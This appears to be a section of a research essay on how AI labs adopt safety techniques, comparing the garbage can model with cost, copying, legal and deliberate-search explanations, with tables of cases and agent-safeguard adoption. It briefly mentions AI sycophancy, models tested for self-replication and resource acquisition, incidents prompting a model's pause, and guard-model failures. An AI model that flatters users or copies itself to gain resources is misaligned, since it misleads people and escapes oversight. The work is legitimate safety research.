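A threshold guides research even before it restricts anyone. Anthropic's researchers knew from the company's policy which danger to work on, how good the remedy had to be and roughly when the company would need it. Most safety teams have to guess all of this. The classifiers had a committed user from the start, whereas sparse autoencoders went years without one. However, researchers may neglect dangers for which nobody has written a threshold, such as sycophancy at OpenAI in early 2025.

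A launch-blocking check works later in the process. In the garbage can simulation, this kind of check kept problems attached to the launch but didn't make anyone stay to solve them. A blocked launch helps only if the lab then assigns people to fix the fault, as OpenAI presumably did between September and November.

Both devices depend on a decision that managers make in advance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, observes that permission to raise a concern does not guarantee that the accident is avoided. It also matters whether the organization has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive, "rather than relitigating the issue each time." Engineers repeatedly warned about the cold before the *Challenger* launch in 1986. They had the right to speak, but managers under pressure weighed their warnings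 and launched.

An agreement of this kind holds only as long as the people who can rewrite it choose to keep it. Kroll and colleagues describe how an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt its bond holdings, and the bank's risk staff responded by changing the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. AI labs face the same temptation because they write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the week of the Opus 4 launch, stressed that such policies were voluntary. California's law makes it harder to revise them quietly but still lets companies set their own thresholds.

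Kroll and colleagues also argue that safety culture grows out of incentives, authority and habit. Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn that engineers tend to think of it as something an organization can install, like an operating system. A company can appoint an official critic, for example, but experiments on teams found that assigned dissent has little effect when colleagues see it as a formality. Similarly, a lab that copied OpenAI's blocking checks might get little from them if its safety staff had no authority to insist that the lab act on a bad result.

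The warning also applies to filters. Kroll and colleagues list reliance on guard models among the ways AI developers mistake safe components for safe systems. They are skeptical of technical fixes in general and underrate how much a good component can help, since the classifiers did stop most attacks. But Anthropic's record supports their narrower point that safe components don't guarantee a safe system. During the bug bounty, faulty software let text through after the classifier had correctly flagged it. In the cybersecurity tests of 2026, the company had switched off its working filters because it wrongly believed the test environment was sealed. In both cases the technique worked as its designers had promised, and the failure came from how people had connected it to the rest of the system.

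## Rival explanations and how to tell them apart

Anthropic built its classifiers for a danger it had already described, so the ordinary picture of adoption explains them well. Several other cases look like garbage can decisions but may have simpler explanations. A lab might use a ready-made technique because it is cheap, because a competitor uses it, because it meets a demand from a court or a customer, or because staff examined the options and found it the best. Any of these reasons can lead a lab to apply an old technique to a new problem. The garbage can reading therefore needs evidence that the other explanations don't predict.

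### Techniques that are cheap or improve the product

On this view, managers weigh a technique's drawbacks against its benefits. Some people who work on AI safety say that a lab uses a technique when the pressure to use it exceeds the inconvenience. Besides computing power, the inconvenience may include the need for skills that machine learning engineers lack, such as managing human raters, or the need for independent testers whose objections managers have to take seriously.

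Among the lab cases, RLHF is the best evidence for this view, since customers preferred the resulting models and training them cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. The view also explains reversals, such as OpenAI's decision to stop switching free users to reasoning models after the switching reportedly reduced daily use. The garbage can model describes how organizations make choices but explains little about why they later reverse them.

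Wang, Li and Tian (2026) make a broader comparison in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They sorted research on safeguards for AI agents, which can run commands, edit files and browse the web for a user, into categories. They then checked which of 21 agent products used each kind of safeguard as of April 2026.

| Safeguard | How it works | Papers | Products using it |
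|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | The user sets which folders, services or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Approval | The user accepts or rejects individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| Written policies | The user writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels | The user marks which data sources to trust | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | A model checks each action against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

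This is a rare record of techniques that companies did not adopt. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies learned from experience that human decisions are more reliable than automated checks. The effort required of the company explains the pattern about as well. An approval prompt is easy to build, and its main burden falls on the user, who may face dozens of prompts during one coding task and start approving them without reading them.

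The paper overstates the mismatch between research and practice. It describes the two unused categories as the most heavily studied, but it counts more papers on written policies than on either. It also treats the 21 products as having reached the same design independently, although their makers can easily look at one another's products. The two categories may not stay unused. By August 2026 Anthropic was describing automated filters that supervised its coding product in autonomous use.

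### Copying under uncertainty

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell 2000, first published 1983) describes three processes that make organizations in the same field so alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others an organization depends on. Mimetic copying occurs when organizations that are unsure what to do imitate their competitors. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share ideas about good practice and take them from one employer to the next.

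*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts one of DiMaggio and Powell's examples. WNET, a public television station in New York, brought in consultants when it faced severe budget cuts. The station had many small, autonomous departments, and the consultants recommended a more top-down structure that would make it "seem modern". The station ended up looking like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compare consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went, because the firms spread a few models across the country.

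METR had a somewhat similar role in the spread of frontier safety policies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) examined five companies' policies and observed that such policies increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in terminology, processes and implementation, as one would expect if companies copied the parts they could see. METR's original concern also spread less widely than the format. In its early tests, METR checked whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources. In the list of covered threats in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only Magic's policy names autonomous replication, though a few others cover related risks under broader headings, such as loss of control.

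Copying is hard to distinguish from garbage can decisions because both are likely in the same conditions. DiMaggio and Powell tie their hypotheses partly to ambiguous goals and uncertain technology, which nearly match two of the three properties of an organized anarchy. Evidence that a lab has vague goals and doesn't fully understand its methods therefore supports both explanations. If the lab is copying, the technique should come from a respected competitor, whereas in the garbage can model it comes from whoever is present. But when the lab hires someone from that competitor, the technique's source no longer distinguishes the two explanations.

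### Law, liability and customers

A lab may also adopt a technique because rules require it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the main rules for frontier developers, including California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's code of practice and the Seoul commitments. They commonly call for developers to publish a safety protocol, assess their models' dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. Nearly all also require security measures such as protection of model weights. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California and the EU set deadlines that depend on the incident's severity. A company subject to these rules has to address each requirement, regardless of who works there.

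For the frontier safety policies, however, much of the influence ran from companies to legislators. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before these rules existed, and legislators later required something similar. Legal compulsion better explains why companies that have yet to publish a policy would do so, and why others can no longer quietly drop theirs.

Studies of other companies suggest that legal pressure strongly influences which practices they adopt but does not fully explain their choices. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (2024) found that financial organizations had converged on human oversight, required testing and decentralized management of AI risk. Participants connected the first two with regulation, but the study concluded that regulation was not the only cause. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that founders of AI startups complied with,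 avoided or resisted the pressures on them. Organizations took up a practice more readily when the law and professional norms both favored it.

Liability probably explains when OpenAI announced its distress routing, but not why it chose a router. A lawsuit or a deadline can force a decision without determining the remedy, so compulsion and the garbage can model may each explain part of the same case.

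### A deliberate search

The last rival explanation is the ordinary one, in which a lab notices a problem, develops a remedy and checks whether it works. In 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model designed for long-running tasks because the model had caused incidents. The company wrote new tests based on these failures and built monitoring that follows a model's whole course of action. It found that versions that did better on the tests also behaved more safely in production. The problem clearly came first here, and OpenAI checked whether the remedy worked. However, this is the company's own account, and tests built from past failures may miss new kinds of failure.

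Searching for remedies may also be getting faster. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI systems search for remedies for ten known alignment failures and compared them with 28 people, each with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant failure. If labs can test many remedies in the time it once took to test one, they have less reason to settle for whatever a colleague already knows.

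This applies mainly to faults that labs can measure, because an automated search needs a way to measure the fault it is trying to fix. The study relied on public benchmarks and automated audits, and it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. It checked for side effects only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following. Its human participants may also have had less time and fewer resources than researchers at a frontier lab.

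### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can be compared on four points: whether the technique is older than the problem, whether people use it for several problems in turn, what determines the timing, and whether anyone compares alternatives.

| Explanation | Order | Several problems in turn | Timing | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage can | Technique first | Common | Follows launches, scandals and deadlines more than severity | Rare |
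| Cost and product value | Either, though a ready technique is cheaper | Common if reuse saves money | When the price falls or customers want it | Mainly on cost, speed and user ratings |
| Copying | Technique first, at another lab | Followers keep the leader's format | Soon after a respected rival adopts it | With what peers do |
| Compulsion | Either | Only as far as the rules require | Follows laws, lawsuits and contracts | With the minimum that would satisfy the demand |
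| Deliberate search | Problem first | Uncommon | Worst problems first | Several remedies, on how well they work |

Some of these tests separate the explanations much better than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that the technique comes first in 80 percent of garbage can decisions, 60 percent of cost-driven decisions and 20 percent of deliberate searches. One case in which the technique came first would then multiply the odds of a garbage can decision over a deliberate search by four, but the odds over a cost-driven decision by only 1.33. Three independent cases would multiply these odds by 64 and about 2.4. A long list of old techniques applied to new problems can therefore rule out deliberate search but provides little evidence against cost.

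Checking whether a lab compared techniques is the better way to test the cost explanation, because a lab that chooses on cost should have measured it. But labs needn't publish their comparisons, so a missing comparison is weak evidence that none took place. Testing the role of timing requires a ranking of problems by severity made before the decision. Without one, anybody can look back and say that the most severe problem was the one the lab dealt with.

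How labs treat a technique after adopting it is another test of these explanations. If cost drives adoption, a lab should drop a technique when it becomes expensive or unpopular, even if its backers remain. If a technique depends on its backers, it should be at risk when they leave. If labs copy each other, they should weaken a practice once respected competitors do. This fits the fact that all three leading labs have made some of their safeguards conditional on what others do.

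### The cases side by side

The table below lists each case's four dates, the technique's earlier purpose, and any known comparison. The last column gives the strongest rival explanation and whether it explains the case as well as or better than the garbage can model. The table omits Anthropic's delays and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra because in those cases the lab held back a model without attaching a technique to the problem.

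| Case | Technique usable | Problem known in the lab | What opened the decision | Who carried it | Earlier purpose | Alternatives compared | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy tests, OpenAI | Late 2022 | Some time before April 2025 | Withdrawal of an update, April 2025 | Not named | Research | None reported | Search, as well |
| Distress routing, OpenAI | August 2025 | By May 2025 | Probably a lawsuit, August 2025 | Not named | Simplifying a menu | None reported | Compulsion, for the timing only |
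| Retrained GPT-5 Instant, OpenAI | October 2025 | By May 2025 | Probably the same lawsuit, though some work was older | Staff and outside clinicians | None | With earlier models | Search, better |
| Parental controls, OpenAI | September 2025 | Unclear | Probably the same lawsuit | Not named | Family use of ChatGPT | None reported | Compulsion, better |
| Filters in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic | In use before July 2026 | July 2026 | Disclosure by OpenAI, July 2026 | Not named | Blocking misuse of released models | Existing filters, checked against the incidents | Search, as well |
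| Steering in an audit, Anthropic | 2024 | 2025 | Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lindsey's team | Interpretability research | Several vectors | Search, as well |
| Critic models, OpenAI | 2022 | By 2022 | None needed | Leike's former colleagues | None | With unaided raters | Product value, better |
| Ending conversations, Anthropic | February 2023 | By 2024 | Probably a welfare assessment, 2025 | Probably Fish | Controlling Bing | None reported | Cost, nearly as well |
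| First frontier safety policy, Anthropic | September 2023 | By 2021 | No outside deadline | ARC Evals | None | None reported | Search, better |
| Later frontier safety policies | September 2023 | Before 2023 at the leading labs | Summits, 2023 to 2025 | Unclear | The first policy | None reported | Copying, as well |
| Audits in the White House accord | Long established in finance | July 2026 | White House lunch, September 2026 | Zuckerberg | Checking company accounts | None reported | Copying, as well |
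| RLHF, OpenAI | 2017 for games, 2020 for language | 2020 | None needed | Lowe and Leike | Robots, games and summaries | With imitation and other training data | Product value, better |
| Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic | 2024, as a prototype | September 2023 | Launch of Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Safeguards researchers | Training harmless chatbots | Yes | Search, better |
| Inoculation prompting, Anthropic | October 2025 | February 2025 | None known | Probably Marks and Roger | None | Yes | Search, better |

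The technique clearly or probably came first in five of the 14 cases: the filters, steering, ending conversations, the accord and RLHF. The problem came first in six, and the other three are mixed or unclear. Distress routing is one of the unclear cases, yet it is among the best examples of a garbage can decision because OpenAI had built the router for something else. So a technique's original purpose may be better evidence of a garbage can decision than when it was developed.

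Closing a chat has been easy for every lab since 2023, so ease alone can't explain why one lab acted in 2025. Fish's arrival the year before can explain the timing. Similarly, every company with a language model to sell had a reason to want RLHF, so product value explains the technique's spread better than it explains why OpenAI was the first to sell it.

Deliberate search has the opposite weakness. It explains the classifiers and inoculation prompting well, but both cases come from published experiments, which nearly always include a comparison. OpenAI may also have carefully compared options before adopting its sycophancy tests, without writing the comparison up.

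### Techniques that left no record

Nearly every row of the table is a technique that a lab adopted, which makes it easy to mistake a common feature for a cause. Suppose labs considered 100 techniques and adopted 20, of which 18 had a committed backer inside the lab. If 72 of the 80 rejected techniques also had one, the share would be 90 percent in both groups, and having a backer would have made no difference. The case studies provide the share for adopted techniques but almost never for rejected ones.

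Labs also keep some of their safety research private. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects conflicting testimony from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work isn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it does publish most of its research relevant to extinction risk. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. Two Anthropic researchers said that staff there were largely free to publish but didn't publish everything, partly because writing papers takes time. The post also cites a *Financial Times* report that some generative AI papers at Google DeepMind faced a six-month embargo.

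*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. The count covers only published work, so we can't tell from it whether researchers did less research or released less of what they did.

According to the post, labs may have several commercial motives for secrecy, though ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, may account for most unpublished work. One suggested motive is that a lab that finds an effective but expensive technique may prefer not to publish it, because outsiders would ask why the lab wasn't using it. If this happens often, comparisons of the rival explanations will understate the role of cost, because the public record will lack the cases in which cost decided whether a lab used a technique.

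Self-driving cars are a parallel case. The post describes an interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues, in which people in the industry treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. The incentive to keep such knowledge private is probably stronger there, because carmakers have to demonstrate safety before they can put a driverless car on the road, while chatbot developers usually don't have to do so before a release.

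When labs publish accounts of adopting a safety technique, they usually present a problem and the remedy they chose, and seldom mention the options they rejected. This makes a lucky match between problem and remedy look like the result of a search, which biases the published record against the garbage can explanation. Research papers may disclose more. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found that the papers were most consistently good at stating their limitations openly. However, the sample was small and judged by one person, and a paper's limitations section covers the experiment, not the decision to use the result.

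A researcher could avoid much of this bias by starting from major launches instead of adoptions. For each launch, they would list the known problems and the available techniques before looking at what the lab used. Wang and colleagues did something similar by starting from categories of research and counting zeros as well as successes.

### Measuring the delay

No study appears to measure reliably how long safety techniques take to get from research to use. gentic.news' *The Deployment Atlas* tries to measure this for AI techniques in general, but its figures are unreliable. Its fastest time from paper to product is 583 days, but Anthropic said it was already using inoculation prompting about a month after the papers on the method appeared. Its slowest time, nine years, is how long it took one particular recent model to use a technique that other products may have used much earlier.

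The atlas also has separate entries for the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and the 2022 paper on InstructGPT. RLHF reached OpenAI's customers in its full form almost five and a half years after the first paper and about nine months after the second. Whether the case looks like a solution waiting for a problem depends largely on which paper you count from.

There are better studies of a different delay, the one between a model's release and outside research on it. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compared language models. The median model was 474 days old when the study of it appeared online. The median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026, partly because there were few old models to study in 2023.

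Slow publication is only part of the reason. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) ranked the models in 12,668 evaluations on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's models were already 10.45 points behind the best publicly available model when the researchers ran their tests. Both studies concern evaluations of what models can do, and neither traces how a safety technique gets into a product. But they suggest that outside research on a particular model will rarely be ready in time for decisions about its launch. A lab then has to rely on its own staff or on existing general techniques, which is consistent with both a deliberate search inside the lab and a garbage can decision.

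Products also influence research. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on understanding models fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025. Robustness, defenses, control of capabilities and threat modeling together rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the most theoretical area, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. The paper connects the change with the spread of chat models.

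This fits poorly with the garbage can model, in which solutions develop largely independently of problems. Researchers seem to have moved toward the problems that products created, as they would if the field as a whole were searching for remedies. However, the figures are shares, so an area's share can fall even while it publishes more papers. They also describe the whole field over five years, so they don't rule out a single lab adopting whatever its staff know in a particular week.

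### Do the theories fit everything?

Every adoption involves a problem, a technique, some people and a date, so a writer who looks for four streams, or for Kingdon's three streams and a policy window, will always find them. The critics who reran the 1972 garbage can simulation made a related complaint about the model.

Cairney, who is sympathetic to Kingdon's framework, argues that its metaphor and flexible concepts apply in most contexts, which is both why it is popular and why it is weak. He says most scholars apply it superficially, without explaining what the metaphor means or connecting the concepts to their results. Cairney and Jones likewise noted in their 2016 review that the framework has a low barrier to entry. Researchers can use its vocabulary without learning a special method or codebook, so studies accumulate faster than knowledge about whether the theory is right.

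Defenders of the framework can reply that most of the fault lies with careless users. A framework that covers health policy, transport and perhaps AI labs has to be general, and researchers can still use it to decide where to look. This is a fair defense of the framework as a guide to research, but it doesn't support the claim that the framework explains a case better than its rivals do.

Turning the metaphor into hypotheses has been a more useful reply. Hemesath and Wenzelburger summarize the main one as saying that policy change is more likely when the streams, an entrepreneur and a window come together. Researchers have used such hypotheses to state what they expected before studying a case in Belarus, and have adapted some to China. At a 2024 conference discussion, scholars in the field called for more such tests, more quantitative work and standard definitions of the main terms.

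The hypothesis is about likelihood, so no single case can refute it. Testing it requires cases where one element is missing, with definitions set before anyone looks at the outcome. For an AI lab, a technique might count as ready if it already works on a full-sized model at a cost the lab has accepted before. A problem might count as recognized if it appears in the lab's own documents before the decision. An entrepreneur might be a named person who argued for the technique and had access to the decision-makers.

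Explanations based on cost or deliberate search would predict many of the same adoptions, since a ready-made technique also costs less to adopt. A sharper test would compare techniques of similar cost and quality that address the same problem, where only one has a backer at the lab. If labs adopted the backed technique much more often, cost and deliberate search would not easily explain the difference. If they adopted both about equally often, that would be evidence against the claim that the people present affect the choice. Doing this properly would require records of the options considered and rejected in launch reviews, which labs have and outsiders generally don't.
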